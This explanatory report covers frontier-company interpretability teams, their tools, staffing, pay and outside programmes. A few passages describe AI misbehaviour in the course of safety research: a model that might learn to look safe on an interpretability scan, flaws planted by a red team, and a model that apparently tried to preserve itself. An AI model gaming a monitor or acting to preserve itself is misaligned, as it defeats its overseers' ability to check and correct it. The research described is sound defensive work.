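# Interpretability teams at frontier AI companies and the tools they release

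## What interpretability research needs and who can supply it

Interpretability research explains what an AI model does by studying the computation inside it, not just its answers. Its best-known branch for language models, mechanistic interpretability, tries to reverse-engineer that computation. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which train some of the most capable models, each employ people to do this work and release some of the results for free as trained components, code or web pages where anyone can look inside a model. Researchers at universities and nonprofits, along with some independent researchers, then build on these releases.

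### What researchers look at inside a model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes each one through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Anyone who runs the model on their own machine can record these numbers, change some of them and see how the output changes.

The hard part is interpreting the network's activations, because a neuron, a single unit of the network that contributes one number, rarely stands for one thing. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

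One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The Astral Codex Ten post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* illustrates this with three neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Three neurons form only three pairs, so this code represents no more concepts than one neuron per concept would, but four neurons form six pairs and 512 form 130,816. If a cat sits on a chair, all three neurons fire, so the network also registers bread. Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition*, which studied tiny networks trained on synthetic data, calls this problem interference and found that the benefit of superposition outweighs it when features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. Neurons in real models also fire at varying strengths instead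 of just being on or off, so researchers speak of directions, which are combinations of neurons in particular proportions.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network meant to undo the mixing. Researchers run a lot of text through the model, record the activations at one point, and train the SAE to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called latents, from a large learned dictionary. They don't specify which concepts the SAE should find, but work out what each latent responds to afterwards by reading the passages on which it fires. In Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), the announcement of a large set of SAEs, one latent fires on parts of "hot cakes", "knock their socks off" and "hit the nail on the head", so it apparently responds to idioms. Such labels are guesses. Astral Codex Ten recounts that a latent researchers had read as "God" might fire on any vaguely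 religious text, or on text with no logical connection to religion.

A transcoder is a relative of the SAE that imitates an MLP, the feed-forward block in each layer of a language model. It learns to produce the MLP's output from the same input while using few active latents, so researchers can see which latents were involved in that step. They can link these steps into an attribution graph, a diagram of which latents influenced which others on one prompt.

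To use a linear probe, a researcher first chooses a property to detect, such as whether a prompt requests something harmful. They collect labelled examples with and without that property, record the model's activations on each, and fit a simple classifier to tell them apart. A probe needs little computing, but it detects only the property that someone chose to label. An SAE can reveal things nobody was looking for, but Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) warned in *Gemma Scope*, the technical paper behind Google DeepMind's announcement, that SAEs, unlike probes, "can be highly expensive and difficult to train", and that the expense was limiting what researchers attempted.

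### People, computing, weights and software

Interpretability research needs people, computing power and storage, access to a model's weights, and software. Universities are short of all four, though some of these shortages are worse than others.

The gap in people is the hardest to measure. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) reports a survey of work on large general-purpose models, in which projects had a median of four contributors and lasted about five months on average. Google DeepMind's announcement credits Gemma Scope to eight people and two advisers, and thanks three more at Neuronpedia, which hosted the demonstration. A well-staffed university lab could match that headcount but would probably find it harder to match the time. In *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, Allen and Taufer (2026) describe academics who also have to serve as proposal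 coordinators, budget planners and project managers, often on top of heavy teaching. This suggests that company researchers may have more uninterrupted time, but neither paper measures it.

Computing is better documented. For *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. The typical respondent could use four GPUs, the processors that train and run models, for days at a time. Most respondents (85%) had no budget for cloud computing, and 41% said their institution's cluster could not spread a job over several machines. One reported waits of two or three days for a GPU. The percentages are rough because the sample was small and recruited through word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels. The survey is also more than two years old, but Allen and Taufer still used its GPU and cloud figures in November 2026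 to describe the academic side of the gap.

There is no equivalent survey of company interpretability teams, and the usual comparisons are between a whole university and a whole company. Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* notes that in the same week of 2024, Princeton announced a purchase of 300 H100s, then Nvidia's best GPU, and Meta announced a purchase of 350,000. *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (2025), which examined more than 50 leading institutions, estimates that university clusters are growing about 18% a year and industrial ones about 78%. If both rates held for five years, university capacity would a little more than double, while industrial capacity would grow about eighteenfold.

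These ratios overstate the gap that matters for interpretability, since a company's chips also train and serve its products. Gemma Scope is a more direct example of what one interpretability project can require. To make it, Google DeepMind saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk, which the company compares to roughly a million copies of English Wikipedia.

Plenty of other research can be done on modest machines. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) examined papers from leading language-processing conferences. Among those from 2025 that gave a GPU count, 35.9% used one or two and only 11.7% used nine or more, and papers that involved industry reported higher capacity. In the survey by Khandelwal and colleagues, 57% of the academics said they already used GPUs to analyse models. A university can therefore easily fit a probe to a small model, but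 it usually cannot train SAEs for every layer of a mid-sized one. Public facilities help a little. According to Allen and Taufer, the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, a US programme that gives researchers computing time, supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years.

Access to weights, the parameters a model learned in training, is closer to all or nothing. Every method described above requires someone to run the model and read its activations, but a customer who uses a model through a company's ordinary API (its programming interface) gets only the output. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists 87 notable models from industry in 2025 and one from academia. The most common form of release was API access, at 45 of 95 models, and the second most common was open weights without restrictions. A company's staff can study the internals of its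 flagship model, while a university group works on models whose weights have been published, such as Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen or the Olmo models from the nonprofit Ai2. At the end of November 2026, Ai2 was making the whole stack behind its AI available to researchers.

Even when a model is free, researchers need enough GPU memory to run it. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes. That fits on four A100s, the data-centre GPUs common among the academics surveyed, which have 80 gigabytes each, but not on four RTX 3090s, a popular desktop card with 24 gigabytes.

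Outsiders have done more to supply their own software than any other input. A research group needs code that runs a model while recording and editing its activations, code that trains dictionaries, and some way to browse the results. Companies write such tools internally and sometimes publish them. Google DeepMind, for example, released Mishax, which it said had enabled much of the work behind Gemma Scope. Universities rely on shared libraries such as SAELens, which the organisation behind Neuronpedia maintains for training and using SAEs. Code for training language models is much scarcer. Stanford HAI counted 95 notable models in 2025, and developers withheld the training code for 80 of them.

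### What each kind of release saves

A release is anything a company publishes for others to build on, and different kinds meet different needs. Open model weights solve the access problem but do not reduce the cost of computing. Trained dictionaries, meaning SAEs and transcoders that a company has already fitted to a model, save users the computing and storage that went into making them, but they work only for that model and the layers the company chose. Code saves engineering time and is the most reusable kind of release, because a group can apply it to another model if it can pay for the run.

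A hosted interface reduces all the resources a researcher needs, since the user needs only a browser. Neuronpedia, an open-source platform created by the former Apple engineer Johnny Lin, lets visitors search more than 50 million latents and other vectors, steer a model's behaviour by altering its activations, and trace attribution graphs. The host sets limits on use, as with Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which are pairs of models that translate activations into English sentences and back. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) gives a default limit of 120 explanation requests per hour for each user, on two models. To study another model this way, a researcher has to train the translators with Anthropic's code or wait for someone else to do so.

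Ready-made parts let a small group skip months of preparation. For a PhD student, that may help about as much as having more people to do the work, which releases don't provide.

The main releases since 2023, with the publication that set off much of the SAE work at the top:

- October 2023: Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) reports splitting a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features.
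- June 2024: OpenAI publishes a paper and code for SAEs, having found 16 million patterns in GPT-4, as the programmer Simon Willison noted that day.
- July 2024: Google DeepMind releases Gemma Scope, more than 400 SAEs for its open-weight Gemma 2 models.
- Early 2025: Neuronpedia opens its own code, so that researchers can host private or public copies.
- June 2025: Neuronpedia announces its first collaboration with Anthropic, on circuit-tracer, a library that draws attribution graphs.
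- December 2025: Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) brings SAEs and transcoders to the Gemma 3 models.
- February 2026: OpenAI's circuit-sparsity release, with a model built to have simpler internal wiring, has its own page in Neuronpedia's *CircuitGPT-Python*.
- May 2026: Natural language autoencoders from Anthropic are available for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, with training code.
- October 2026: Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present the J++ lens, a tool for reading concepts out of a model's middle layers, with code, trained lenses and a hosted demonstration.

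### Subsidy and agenda

A research subsidy is the computing, storage or engineering time that a release saves outside researchers. It need not involve money, although Anthropic is also listed among Neuronpedia's funders. A research agenda is the set of questions, methods and models that researchers in a field choose to work on. Agendas change. For example, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had shifted over the past year from trying to decompose models fully towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Does making some research easier determine which research gets done?

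Cost seems to affect which experiments researchers run. According to Khandelwal and colleagues, academic groups often give up on controlled experiments that would require training a model from scratch. Their example is CLIP, an influential image-and-text model from 2021. Researchers at first credited its gains to its training objective, and more controlled experiments didn't show until 2023 that they had given the objective too much credit. Khandelwal and colleagues suggest that the field settled on an approach too early as a result. This one case from computer vision cannot establish that subsidies draw researchers towards the work they make cheaper. But Google DeepMind plainly hoped for a similar effect when it announced in 2024 that it aimed to make Gemma 2 "the best model family for open mechanistic interpretability research".

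The rival explanation is that companies and outsiders were excited by the same idea at the same time, and that the releases sped up work that would have happened anyway. Neuronpedia's catalogue gives this some support. It includes SAEs trained by the nonprofit EleutherAI, the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University and individual researchers. Many of these SAEs are for Llama, Qwen and Olmo models, which Gemma Scope does not cover.

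The timing of outside papers and the models they study can help distinguish the two explanations. If company subsidies determine what outsiders work on, outside papers should concentrate on the models for which a company has released tools, appear after the release, and become less frequent when the company stops releasing new tools. If shared interest determines it, outsiders should keep building their own dictionaries where no company offers any, and should adopt or drop methods for reasons largely unrelated to which tools are free.

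## Anthropic's interpretability team

Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* prompted much of the outside work on SAEs, so the advantages its team had over a university group matter. The team started when the company did, in 2021, with research that needed fairly little engineering. By 2026 it was advertising for people who could collect and shuffle petabytes of activations.

### From image models to Claude

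Chris Olah, the team's research lead, worked on interpretability at Google and then at OpenAI before he helped to found Anthropic. In those years the field mostly studied vision models, and researchers found single neurons that represented recognisable things. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and another of its founders, describes a neuron that detected cars partly from the activity of wheel-detecting neurons lower in the picture. His essay, which Reece (2025) had quoted on his blog by 24 April 2025, is partly a history of the team, and he admits that what he saw at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic influenced his account.

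Anthropic's founders made interpretability central to the company and shifted their interpretability work from images to language. According to Amodei, in 2021 they worked out some of the mathematics and built some of the software this required, and soon found mechanisms that let a model copy text and continue patterns. Superposition made most single neurons unreadable, which held the team back until it found that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) could extract cleaner concepts, such as "genres of music that express discontent". Amodei says others discovered this in parallel, which gives some support to the view that companies and outsiders were following the same idea.

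Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024) describes how the team then scaled the method from a small model in October 2023 to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's commercial models, in May 2024. The team found tens of millions of features, its word for latents that seem to match a concept. Amodei puts the number at over 30 million, but he thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case the team had found about 3% or less. To show that a feature affected behaviour, the researchers amplified one. The resulting model, Golden Gate Claude, kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge in unrelated conversations.

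The team moved from studying single features to studying circuits, which are groups of features that act on one another. When someone asks Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature triggers a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" and "capital" together lead to "Austin". As of 2025, the team had traced only a small number of circuits, by hand, and Amodei expected a model to contain millions.

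The team's later work is more varied. RSS Parrot's copy of its publication feed, *Transformer Circuits Thread*, includes a December 2025 cross-post on training language models to answer questions about their own activations, an April 2026 study of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a May 2026 tool for visualising attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiments on Claude because Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights.

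### Staff, management and pay

Anthropic counted 18 people on the team in June 2024, which is the firmest figure for its size. It also wanted to hire at least five senior engineers and two managers. Filling just those seven posts would have brought the team to 25 if nobody had left. Anthropic still described the team as growing in January 2026, so it is probably now well above 18. Author lists don't narrow this down much. A post in the May 2026 *Circuits Updates* lists Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner as authors and Harish Kamath as editor, which gives a minimum of only four.

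Few of the team's members in 2024 could have trained in interpretability, since the field hardly existed when they were students. Anthropic listed neuroscience, mathematics, biology, physics, data visualisation and software engineering among their backgrounds. Most worked in San Francisco, and others were in Boston, New York, Seattle and London. In a job advertisement online in January 2026, *Research Scientist, Interpretability*, Anthropic asked for a strong research record "in any field" and some work on interpretability. It also warned applicants that the field's first textbook was years away.

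By April 2024 the team had split into three subteams. Anthropic's *Team Manager, Interpretability* explains that each subteam needed research, engineering, project management and people management, which became too much for one person to lead as the subteam grew. The company therefore preferred to pair a technical lead with a manager, who would handle careers, hiring and projects but would not have primary responsibility for the research direction.

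Anthropic still paired a manager with a research lead, but the manager's job became more technical. In 2024, a year of technical experience was only an advantage. In its listing for a *Research Manager, Interpretability*, online in January 2026, Anthropic asked for a background in machine learning or a related field and expected the manager to work on direction with the research lead. It had no opening for the role at the time but was collecting expressions of interest, and it was hiring scientists and engineers.

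In January 2026, Anthropic offered engineers and scientists on its interpretability team the same pay, up to $560,000. By March it had raised the maximum for scientists to $850,000. A third-party copy of its *Research Engineer, Interpretability* job posting from June still listed the old range for engineers.

| Role | Advertisement online in | Annual salary |
|---|---|---|
| Team manager | April 2024 | $320,000–485,000 |
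| Research manager (no open post) | January 2026 | $340,000–425,000 |
| Research engineer | January 2026 | $315,000–560,000 |
| Research scientist | January 2026 | $315,000–560,000 |
| Research scientist | March 2026 | $350,000–850,000 |
| Research engineer | June 2026 | $315,000–560,000 |

Between January and March Anthropic also changed its wording from "expected base compensation" to "annual compensation range", which could cover more than salary. The scientists' raise still appears to be real, because the June advertisement for engineers used the new wording with the old numbers. Equity is additional. Employing 18 people on the lowest salary in the table would cost about $5.7 million a year.

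In its job advertisements from 2024 to 2026, Anthropic consistently called a mechanistic understanding "the most robust way to make advanced systems safe". According to the January 2026 versions, the team often worked with two other research groups, Alignment Science and Societal Impacts, and had a joint project on model architectures with the staff who run pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. Engineers were to build tools that let other teams use its research to make models safer.

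### Why the team needs engineers

The team's early papers, such as *Toy Models of Superposition*, required little engineering. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) required more, and by June 2024 Anthropic expected engineering to be one of the main bottlenecks in interpretability.

The first is shuffling. Activations recorded one after another often come from the same passage, and an SAE that receives them in that order can learn patterns that reflect only the order, so researchers shuffle the data before training. At first, all the data fit on one GPU and shuffling was trivial. By the time of *Towards Monosemanticity*, the team had 100 billion activations from one 512-neuron layer of a small model. At two bytes per neuron, each activation took up about a kilobyte, for a total of 100 terabytes.

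The team's first solution was quick to write. It generated a random order for the whole dataset and divided the output among a number of jobs. Each job had to read all the data from beginning to end to write out its own share, so the process took hours and later days. If each job can hold 100 gigabytes in memory, a dataset of 100 terabytes needs 1,000 jobs, which together read 100 petabytes. Doubling the dataset doubles both the number of jobs and the amount each one reads, so the total quadruples.

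The replacement works in passes:

1. Each job reads only its own portion of the data and shuffles it.
2. The job deals the result out into, say, 100 files.
3. The first files from all the jobs together make up the first hundredth of the final dataset, the second files make up the second hundredth, and so on.
4. Each hundredth still needs shuffling. If it fits in one machine's memory, a single job can finish it, and if it doesn't, the team repeats the process on that hundredth.

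With 100 gigabytes of memory and 100 files per job, one pass can shuffle 100 gigabytes, two can shuffle 10 terabytes, and three can shuffle a petabyte. The 100-terabyte dataset needs three passes, so the jobs read 300 terabytes in total, about 1/300 of what the first method would read under the same assumptions. Anthropic says the team stopped thinking about shuffling after the change.

The second example is the pages where researchers look up what a feature responds to. For each feature, the team wanted the tokens that activated it most strongly, a random sample of others that activated it, and its activity on the surrounding text. It drew these from 100 million tokens. A million features would make 100 trillion combinations of feature and token, and the team had several million.

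The team split both the tokens and the features among many jobs. Each job kept the strongest examples and a random sample from its slice, and a second round of jobs merged the results. Getting the surrounding text was harder, because each feature's examples were scattered across the dataset and a job that handled a group of features could not read just the parts it needed. The team added a step in which jobs went through the dataset slice by slice and saved the relevant activations in a separate file for each group of features. Without a pipeline like this, researchers could train a dictionary of millions of features but would have no practical way to find out what they meant.

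Neither problem was new to computer science. Anthropic says this about the shuffle, which its team solved by adapting a method from a public blog post by Jane Street, a trading firm. A university group could have read the same post, but it would have lacked 100 terabytes of fast storage, the machines to run the jobs, and someone with the time to write and maintain the code. Google DeepMind later saved about 200 times as much data for Gemma Scope.

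Because most research ideas fail, Anthropic's interpretability team held back on infrastructure until an idea showed results, then built enough to run a larger experiment, and repeated this as its confidence grew. By January 2026, the team's examples of an engineer's work included a pipeline for petabytes of activations and Garcon, an internal tool that lets researchers access a model's internals from a notebook, a document for writing and running code.

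### Amodei's target for 2027

Amodei wrote in his essay that AI companies might have built a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2026 or 2027, and that he considered it "basically unacceptable" for people to be totally ignorant of how such systems worked. Anthropic was therefore "doubling down" on interpretability, with the goal that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems".

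He compared the long-run aim to an MRI scan. A company would scan a model for signs of deception, power-seeking or weak points that users could exploit, adjust the training, and scan it again. However, companies should be very hesitant to train a production model directly on the scan results, because the model might learn to appear safe on the scan, which would no longer be an independent check.

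Amodei makes a more cautious forecast in the same essay. He would "bet strongly" that interpretability will become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. The 2027 goal is several years ahead of that forecast. Both could come true if the 2027 tools work on most problems in the models of the day and later tools work on much stronger models. But he doesn't define "most" or "reliably", and nobody can calculate what share of a model's problems a tool catches without knowing how many problems the model has.

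One way around this is to plant flaws in a model. In an experiment that Amodei describes, a red team gave a model a flaw and several blue teams tried to find it. More than one succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. With enough trials like this, a company could measure how often its tools find planted flaws. However, flaws that arise by accident in training may look different inside a model. Amodei also does not report whether the teams that used the tools did better than those that didn't.

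Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Interpretability* (2026), a rewritten job advertisement from March, again compares the team's work to neuroscience. According to the June copy, the research is "now applied directly in safety audits on frontier models, with real deadlines", and engineering and infrastructure have become a bottleneck. The audit work fits the move towards near-term safety work in Lindsey's update on the team's priorities. That move may make the 2027 goal easier to reach, since a team can look for signs of deception without first cataloguing a billion concepts.

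The audits are good evidence that Anthropic finds the research useful, but much weaker evidence that the research is close to the target. A tool can be worth using in an audit even if it catches only one problem that other tests missed. Judging how close the research is would require a detection rate, which neither the advertisements nor Lindsey's update gives.

Amodei also wanted other people to do this research. He urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into it, and warned that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage in industries that have to explain their decisions. He thought it a natural fit for academics and independent researchers because they could study many parts of it "without needing huge computational resources". This is compatible with the team's trouble with shuffling if the parts that need little computing are those that come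 after someone has trained the dictionaries. He was also puzzled that the subject sometimes met cultural resistance in universities, and mentioned reports that a major machine-learning conference had rejected a popular interpretability workshop on what seemed to be a pretext.

### The Fellows programme

Anthropic pays some outsiders directly through its Fellows Program for AI safety research, which began as a pilot for 10 to 15 people. The first fellows were to start in March 2025. They would work full-time for six months with a mentor from Anthropic but would not be employees, and each was meant to finish a paper as first or joint first author.

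Anthropic says it offered fellows in the cohorts starting in May and July 2026 $3,850 a week in the United States for four months, plus about $15,000 a month for computing. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* reports the same amounts for the cohort due to begin that autumn. Over four months, the total is about $67,000 for the fellow and $60,000 for computing. Most of the academics Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed had no cloud budget.

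The pilot grew quickly, with more than 200 fellows since early 2025, according to Anthropic's call for applications to the January 2027 cohort. At the 2026 rates, 200 four-month fellowships would cost about $25 million, excluding mentors' time, though earlier cohorts may have had different terms. Interpretability received only part of this. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists five tracks, including AI security, reinforcement learning, and economics and policy, and interpretability is one of several subjects within the safety track.

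Anthropic has given two sets of figures on what became of the fellows, and they measure different things. Before the January 2026 deadline, it said that over 80% had produced papers and over 40% had received a full-time offer. In the call for the January 2027 cohort, it said that over 65% had published work and over 35% of those in past cohorts had joined the company. The later numbers are lower, but not every paper is published, some people turn down offers, and recent fellows have had less time to publish or join. More than a third is still a high share, and it makes the programme a recruiting channel as well as a grant.

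Fellows mostly use open models and public APIs, so other researchers can build on their work more easily than on the team's studies of Claude. Two Fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, worked on the open-source circuit-tracing release, mentored by Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic. The team's own publications can also include Fellows' work, such as a project on a new kind of SAE in the June 2026 *Circuits Updates*.

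The programme influences the research agenda more directly than a release does. A release makes certain projects easier, but researchers decide whether to take them up. In the programme, mentors pitch ideas, fellows choose among them and develop them with the mentors, and Anthropic pays for the time. Fellows' papers can therefore distort measurements of how far outside research follows company releases, because the fellows may not be employees but still chose their subjects from a list drawn up by Anthropic staff.

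### The investment in Goodfire

Amodei also wrote that Anthropic was investing in interpretability start-ups. The one on record is Goodfire, which raised $50 million in April 2025. PYMNTS's *Anthropic-Backed Goodfire Raises $50 Million to Access AI’s ‘Internal Thoughts’* repeated a report by The Information that this was Anthropic's first investment in another start-up. Menlo Ventures, which led the round, supports this in *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* (2025), calling it Anthropic's first direct investment in another company. Anthropic already had an indirect link to Goodfire through the Anthology Fund, which Menlo leads jointly with Anthropic and which had backed Goodfire in an earlier round.

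Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* names Anthropic among the investors and quotes Amodei, who called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making AI systems understandable. The investment shows Anthropic's interest in the field, but neither announcement gives the company's share of the $50 million.

Many of the people at Goodfire came from the same small group of researchers. Tom McGrath, a co-founder, had helped start DeepMind's interpretability team, and he commented on drafts of Amodei's essay. Nick Cammarata had started OpenAI's team with Olah. Menlo also credits Lee Sharkey, who co-founded the safety organisation Apollo Research before joining Goodfire, with pioneering the use of SAEs in language models. As an investor in Goodfire, Menlo has reason to praise its staff, but the claim is consistent with Amodei's remark that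 Anthropic was not alone in discovering the method.

In February 2026 Goodfire raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* does not name Anthropic among the investors, although it mentions "others". Goodfire develops its main platform, Ember, for paying customers, giving them access to a model's internals and ways to change its behavior. Anthropic's money therefore helped build a commercial product, and academics benefit only where Goodfire publishes its methods or lets them use its tools.

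## The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's research on the internals of language models, once worked for Chris Olah at Anthropic, and Olah had earlier led a similar team at OpenAI. The three companies drew on one small circle of researchers. Google DeepMind has kept many of its people while changing what they work on, whereas OpenAI has repeatedly reorganised the teams around its interpretability research. By late 2026, it was hard to tell from public information where in the company that research was done.

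### Google DeepMind's team

Tom McGrath, who later co-founded Goodfire, helped start the team before Nanda led it. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025 for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says Nanda expected to do research without managing anyone. When the team's lead stepped down, Nanda took over with no management experience. He was probably in charge by July 2024, because Lieberum and colleagues name him as one of three people who provided leadership for Gemma Scope. Wiblin also mentions Nanda's "four years at Google DeepMind", but that leaves almost no time for his work at Anthropic, which was founded in 2021.

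Nanda's team produced Gemma Scope. Been Kim runs another interpretability team at the company, and Nanda praises her work in the first part of the interview, published by 80,000 Hours. She and Lisa Schut studied AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program. They found chess problems that AlphaZero could solve but a group of grandmasters could not, then taught the grandmasters the strategic idea behind its moves.

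His team is part of the AGI Safety and Alignment Team, which Rohin Shah leads and which works on severe risks from more advanced AI. Google DeepMind estimated in August 2024 that it had 30 to 50 people working on AGI alignment and frontier safety, depending on where one drew the boundaries. The group had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in 2024 up to that point.

Google DeepMind has not published a headcount for interpretability alone. Ten people wrote the first Gemma Scope paper, including Shah and Anca Dragan, who ran larger groups. That list is consistent with a team of about ten in mid-2024, roughly half the size of Anthropic's at the time. This is an inference, because some of the ten may have belonged to other teams and some of Nanda's staff may have worked on other things.

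By July 2025, according to Wiblin's interview, the wider safety team had set up a small engineering group to speed up everyone's research, including the interpretability team's. Nanda said a small team with unusual needs could gain a lot from this, even at a mature technology company where people might assume there was nothing left to improve.

### The goals of April 2024

In April 2024, the Google DeepMind team's two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic research on how SAEs behave. The team described these goals in a progress update, which collected short findings that were not ready for a paper and used a format inspired by Anthropic's monthly updates.

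Nanda's team also tested ideas from Anthropic. When researchers train an SAE, some of its latents go "dead", meaning they stop firing on any input. One remedy is resampling, which resets the dead latents. In January 2024, Anthropic proposed another, "ghost grads", which adds a term to the training objective. Nanda's team replicated this method and found that it worked less well than resampling. Multiplying the extra term by the proportion of dead latents made it competitive, but the team saw no strong reason to switch. The team also tried some of the training changes that Anthropic suggested in February and adopted only one, a new default setting for the optimiser. When the team trained SAEs on a tiny network from *Toy Models of Superposition*, it found the network too simple to stand in for a language model.

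The team also ran its own experiments. An SAE has an encoder, which computes how strongly each latent should fire, and a decoder, which holds the dictionary of directions. Either part could cause an SAE to perform badly. The team kept the decoder but replaced the encoder with a direct search for a good combination of latents for each activation. SAEs trained to use many latents at once had better dictionaries than those trained to use few, even when the search could use only a few.

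Anthropic's published notes therefore influenced what researchers at Google DeepMind tried, without a free tool. Google DeepMind could act on the notes because it already had the computing power, the engineers and its own software. This makes it harder to attribute the field's shared interest in SAEs to subsidies, at least among the companies.

The team pursued these goals for about a year, then shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to "pragmatic interpretability", a change Google DeepMind calls a strategic pivot.

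### Who built Gemma Scope

Both Gemma Scope papers include notes on who did what. Ten authors shared the work in 2024, and Callum McDougall led most of the work in 2025.

| Task | Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma Scope 2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | Lieberum and Varma, with Conmy | Adapted from the 2024 code |
| SAE design | Rajamanoharan | Mostly the 2024 design |
| Evaluation | Lieberum | McDougall, for the interpretability tests |
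| Early access and public release | Conmy, with Smith | McDougall |
| Tutorial | Smith | McDougall, adapting Smith's |
| Writing the paper | Lieberum, with Rajamanoharan | McDougall |
| Leadership or advice | Dragan, Shah and Nanda | Nanda |

The 2024 training code relied on an older internal codebase, most of which János Kramár had written. He also wrote Mishax, the library that adapted the team's code to the newest Gemma models, and Nicolas Sonnerat helped make it public. Nanda wrote the list of open problems for outsiders to work on and coordinated the launch with other parts of the company.

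The project also depended on people who were not authors. Lieberum and colleagues thank five people for help with the Gemma side of the release and three for help with Hugging Face, the site where researchers download the SAEs. Unlike a university group of ten equally good researchers, the interpretability team did not have to build its own release operation, because Google already had staff who published Gemma models.

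Google DeepMind lists six authors for Gemma Scope 2, all of whom except McDougall also co-wrote the first paper. The engineering was harder the second time, partly because some of the new dictionaries covered several layers at once, but one person could probably lead the project because much of the code and design already existed. The notes credit Vikrant Varma and Lewis Smith, who are not among the six authors, for earlier work that the project reused.

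By the time Gemma Scope 2 came out, the team had moved most of its effort away from SAEs, so the list may also be shorter because the team assigned fewer people to the project. Both explanations could be true, and the papers don't include the working hours needed to tell them apart.

The shorter author list does not mean the team had shrunk. Five of the six authors also worked on *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, a June 2026 study of a model that generates text by diffusion, refining a whole passage over many steps instead of writing one token at a time. That study had 14 authors, but it was a collaboration with another group, so its author count does not give the team's size either.

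### Students and other outside researchers

Nanda's influence on the field comes partly through people Google DeepMind does not employ. He mentors scholars through MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced researchers. According to his MATS mentor profile, *Neel Nanda*, he has mentored about 60 scholars so far. Wiblin's 2025 count was 50 junior researchers, seven of whom were working at major AI companies. Even if many of the projects were short, Nanda has supervised several times as many people as his team probably employs.

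Shah and Farquhar (2026) report in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that members of the wider safety team had advised on more than 70 pieces of outside work in two years. They do not say how many of these were about interpretability.

Farquhar and Shah (2026) explain in *We're hiring! (July 2026)* why the company allows it. Staff often have ideas that gain little from being pursued inside a frontier lab, so it can be better for someone else to carry them out. They also regard mentoring as an investment in the field, and many of the people they advised now work full-time on safety at Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI or the UK's AI Security Institute.

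Google DeepMind has used some of the outside work in its releases. Nanda published a paper on transcoders in June 2024 with two coauthors from outside the company, Jacob Dunefsky and Philippe Chlenski. Gemma Scope included one set of transcoders the following month, and Gemma Scope 2 had them for every layer. A 2024 study by Connor Kissane, Robert Krzyzanowski, Conmy and Nanda found that SAEs trained on a base model usually work on the chat version too. The Gemma Scope 2 team used this finding to save computing by fine-tuning the finished base-model SAEs for the chat model. The Gemma Scope 2 paper describes the finding as a prior DeepMind result, though Kissane and Krzyzanowski had come through MATS.

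This complicates the test of whether outside research follows company releases. Outside researchers were working on transcoders before Google DeepMind released any, so here the release followed the research. But they were working with the head of the company's interpretability team, so their paper is not evidence of independent interest. Papers with a company mentor need to be counted separately, as do papers by Anthropic's Fellows.

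Changes in Nanda's views can also affect what his students work on. According to MATS, he has become more pessimistic about ambitious mechanistic interpretability since mid-2024 and now does less basic science. He offers scholars projects such as detecting deception or working out why a model did something alarming. His team had already investigated a model that appeared to be trying to preserve itself, and traced the behaviour to ambiguous instructions. Shah and Farquhar say the team then supervised outside work to establish such investigations as a field, which they call model forensics.

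Mentoring gives universities access to experienced people, one of the things they lack, but the companies also hire from universities. Nanda told Wiblin that he had persuaded Josh Engels to leave a PhD in interpretability a few years early and join his team. Engels had found that models represent some concepts as circles instead of single directions, and the first Gemma Scope paper had suggested that outsiders work out how SAEs could capture them. By 2026 Engels was one of the three main contributors to the DiffusionGemma study.

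In the same interview, Nanda said that a PhD is often a better place than a company to develop a new research agenda, because students can do what they want and managers in industry tolerate that less. If he is right, hiring students early may get more research done now but reduce the supply of new ideas.

### OpenAI's Clarity and Superalignment teams

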